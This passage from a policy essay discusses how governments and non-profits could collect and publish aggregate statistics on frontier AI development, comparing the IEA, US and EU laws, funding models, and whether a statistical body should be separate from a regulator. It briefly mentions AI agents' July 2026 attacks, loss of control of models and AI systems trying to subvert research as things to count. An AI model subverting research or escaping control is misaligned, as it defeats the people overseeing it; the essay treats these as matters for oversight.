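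A non-profit could reduce this danger with contracts that committed developers to report for, say, five years. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar multi-year agreement for model testing, which would cover both the funding a company provides and access to its models, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

### An international organisation

National offices can't easily cover an industry that spans borders. The International Energy Agency (IEA) deals with this by working through governments. Oil-importing countries founded it in 1974, and it now has more than 30 members. Their energy ministries or statistical offices collect data from companies and send the IEA national figures. The founding agreement also requires members to ensure that oil companies in their territory supply certain information. The IEA therefore depends on its members' legal powers.

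Senior officials from member countries sit on the governing board of the International Energy Agency (IEA). The board appoints the executive director and weights some votes by each country's oil consumption. Governments provide most of the money. No company can cut the IEA's budget, but a large government can threaten to. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States would leave unless the IEA changed how it worked. He objected mainly to its forecasts of oil demand. That November the IEA brought back a scenario it had dropped in 2020, in which governments adopt no new policies and oil demand keeps growing.

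The IEA could defend that choice on its merits, since several governments had weakened their climate policies. The scenario was also a forecast, and nobody showed that the IEA had altered any historical data. But outsiders couldn't tell how much the threat had influenced the choice.

An AI agency would depend even more on one member, because all five developers in Epoch's estimates belong to American companies. If the United States left, the agency would have almost nothing to count. It could also publish totals only for groups of countries, because one country's total might be a single company's figure.

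The great advantage of an international body would be Chinese participation. Chinese developers are unlikely to report to the Census Bureau, but their government might send a national total to an agency in which it had a vote. China has been an associate, but not a full member, of the International Energy Agency since 2015. Negotiating a treaty would probably take years, so it makes more sense to start with national figures and create an international body later to combine them.

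### What current laws and bills would collect

Governments have already begun to collect some facts about frontier AI. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What developers would report to officials | What officials would publish or report in aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | A yearly anonymised incident report, from 2027 |
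| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Annual reports from the state's AI office |
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Training compute, training time and energy use, on request; serious incidents | No regular total for compute |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee, with a revision under way | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal risks every three months | A yearly anonymised incident report to Congress and the President, from 2028 |
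| ARI's framework | A proposal | Automation of AI research, every quarter | A yearly report on automation |

California's report will be the first official aggregate data on frontier AI required by law, but it may contain very little. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The first report could leave out the July 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents, the best-known AI incident of the year. A reader who didn't know the definition might take a low incident count as good news.

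The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same term, critical safety incident, but doesn't require a loss of control to cause injury. OpenAI's July incident would probably have counted. If the bill passed with this definition, the federal count could be much higher than California's for the same events. The yearly report would go to Congress and the President, but the bill doesn't require that it be made public. Officials would have to leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret or national security.

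The bill's future is uncertain. Its sponsors introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own duties in areas such as incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a summary that Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November would keep state laws with stronger protections.

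*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original, has not joined the revision. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Cato notes that the President could still veto what they pass.

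Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would send reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department and override some state laws on incident reporting. Anthropic may have good practical reasons to prefer one federal report to several state ones. But if the federal definition of a major incident were narrower than the states' definitions, the public could lose figures that the states would have collected.

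None of these laws or bills would produce the quarterly compute total. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it requires developers to record how much compute they used to train each model and to give that record to the European Commission's AI Office when asked. The Commission could add these figures up, but they cover finished models rather than quarters, and the law doesn't require it to publish a total.

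Only one proposal in the table would regularly measure how far AI has taken over research. It comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that also published Maksimov's work on energy data. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that companies file a confidential return every quarter and another within four business days of any large change. The requirement would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

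The returns would mainly report measures an auditor could check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research and the share of AI output that people examine. Companies' own estimates, such as how many researchers their AI systems are worth, would only supplement these. Congress would set the broad categories, and officials would write the detailed rules. The government would publish a combined report once a year.

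A yearly report would be too slow, because an average for 2026 would hide most of the jump in Anthropic's figure between February and August. Since the returns would arrive every quarter, the government could publish a few totals quarterly and keep the longer analysis for the annual report. ARI does not say how it would protect individual companies in a combined report on so few, so the rules would have to cover that too.

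### Who pays

A body's funders can put pressure on it without commenting on its figures. In 2001 Enron, the energy company, was asked to give $500,000 over five years to a new foundation for international accounting standards. An Enron executive asked whether the money would bring access to the people in charge, according to an email that a Senate committee later released. Enron was hiding its debts at the time and collapsed that December. In 2002 Congress required public companies to pay a fee to fund the main American accounting standards board, so the board no longer had to ask them for donations.

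A compulsory fee would also suit an AI data body. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers for the cost of their registration, which shows that legislators will consider fees in this industry. An equal fee for each company would be better than one proportional to compute, which would reveal each company's share of the total. If the body cost $20 million a year, for example, a developer that paid a proportional fee of $8 million would reveal that it had 40% of the compute. Dividing the cost equally among five developers would come to $4 million each, which all of them could easily afford.

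ARI offers some useful safeguards for outside organisations that inspect AI companies. Developers would pay into a fund, which the regulator would use to pay the inspectors. No inspector could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A statistical body with only five payers couldn't set that limit below 20%, since at least one of them must provide that much. It could instead collect several years' fees in advance, so that an angry company or legislature couldn't harm it right away.

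Outsiders can also look for signs of industry capture. Under the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the head of the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether private inspectors were still independent of the AI industry. A similar review of the data body could list its income, its board members' interests and the jobs its former staff had taken.

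Nguyen and colleagues would go further and separate funding by task. Companies could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders could pay for deciding what counts as safe. For statistics, companies could fund the software that records their chip use, but not the people who write the definitions. This division seems sensible because a firm can do much more damage by choosing what to count than by paying for the software.

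### Should the same body also enforce the law?

The argument for separating statistics from enforcement is that people who fear punishment give less accurate answers. This has happened with trade statistics. American importers declare the value of their goods to customs officials, who use it to charge tariffs, and the Census Bureau turns the same declarations into import statistics. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, its figures for imports from China fell relative to China's figures for the same trade. Economists at the Federal Reserve attributed much of the change to importers avoiding the tariffs. The figures had become less accurate without anyone interfering with the statisticians, because accurate declarations now cost importers more in tariffs.

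Banking provides the best argument for having a regulator run the body. American banks send detailed returns to their regulators every quarter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes totals from them. Banks have a reason to misreport, since a bad return can lead to an order to raise more money or stop paying dividends. The figures are still useful, largely because examiners regularly visit the banks and can look at the loans behind them. A statistical office rarely has anyone who can do that.

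Separation has other drawbacks. A developer may have to send similar figures to two offices, and the offices may use different definitions. Statisticians could also learn that a developer had almost stopped reviewing its AI systems' work but have no right to warn anyone.

ARI proposes a compromise in which one authority could both collect the returns and enforce safety standards. The law would remove one reason to lie by protecting developers from being penalised for a truthful disclosure alone. They could also correct honest mistakes without punishment, but would be penalised for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep records.

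But the word "alone" limits the promise. ARI would let officials use what they learned to judge whether a company had followed its own safety plan, and to tighten its reporting duties. A developer that truthfully reported having too little human review might avoid a fine for its return but still be investigated because of it. The FRONTIER Act would offer even less protection. Its reporting section requires officials to limit access to incident reports, but it also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them and does not ban using a report against the company that filed it.

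Who should run the body may depend on what it asks companies to report. A regulator can already demand and check some figures, as the EU can with the compute behind a particular model. Keeping the same figure in a statistical return secret from the regulator protects little, and a company that lied in one return would have to lie in both. Other figures, such as the number of times AI systems tried to subvert research, depend on the company's willingness to look for incidents and report them. A company can keep that count low by not looking, and electricity bills and chip sales would not reveal this. The body should therefore keep such figures from anyone who can punish the company.

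Developers would still need to report serious incidents separately to the regulator, and the law would punish them for failing to do so. They would also include these incidents in a quarterly count for the statisticians, which would help to show how common such events are.

### Splitting the work between two bodies

One way to get both legal power and independence is to have a regulator collect the data and a statistical office publish the totals, as the United States does with import statistics. The regulator already has the power to require companies to report data and the engineers to understand it. The statisticians decide how to combine the figures and when to release them, so the regulator can't adjust or delay a total that reflects badly on its own work.

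Under this design, the regulator would hold all five returns and could add them up, so its officials could know every total before the public did. Rules on early access could forbid them to calculate or share the totals, but nobody could easily check whether they complied. Companies would also still fear enforcement, because the regulator would be the first to read each return.

It is better to reverse these roles, so that a statistical agency collects the returns directly from developers and publishes the totals. The regulator sends the agency any data it has already gathered, such as compute figures for individual models, so companies don't have to report the same number twice. The agency sends the regulator nothing about individual companies. The Census Bureau has long had this arrangement with the tax authorities, which send it business tax records but can't see its survey returns.

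The agency would still need engineers. It could swear in specialists from universities or non-profits, but should avoid borrowing them from CAISI if CAISI becomes an enforcer. Borrowed engineers couldn't forget what they had seen in the returns when they went back to investigating the same companies. Independent groups such as Epoch AI should keep making their own estimates without access to the returns. If they joined the agency, readers would lose one of the few outside checks on it.

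Two bodies can also blame each other for mistakes, and each data transfer risks a leak. A written agreement could name the office responsible for each step, and the statistical agency could publish a list of every dataset it received.

An American version of this design would need a new law, or at least a Census Bureau willing to interpret its present powers broadly, and neither is likely to produce a figure within months. A non-profit could start sooner by asking companies to report their total compute voluntarily, which is probably the question that would alarm them least. The contracts should specify from the beginning what happens when an official agency takes over. The non-profit could hand over its definitions, software and published totals immediately, as the National Bureau of Economic Research in effect did when it lent Kuznets to the government. It should transfer old returns only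 if the companies agree, because they supplied them under a different promise.
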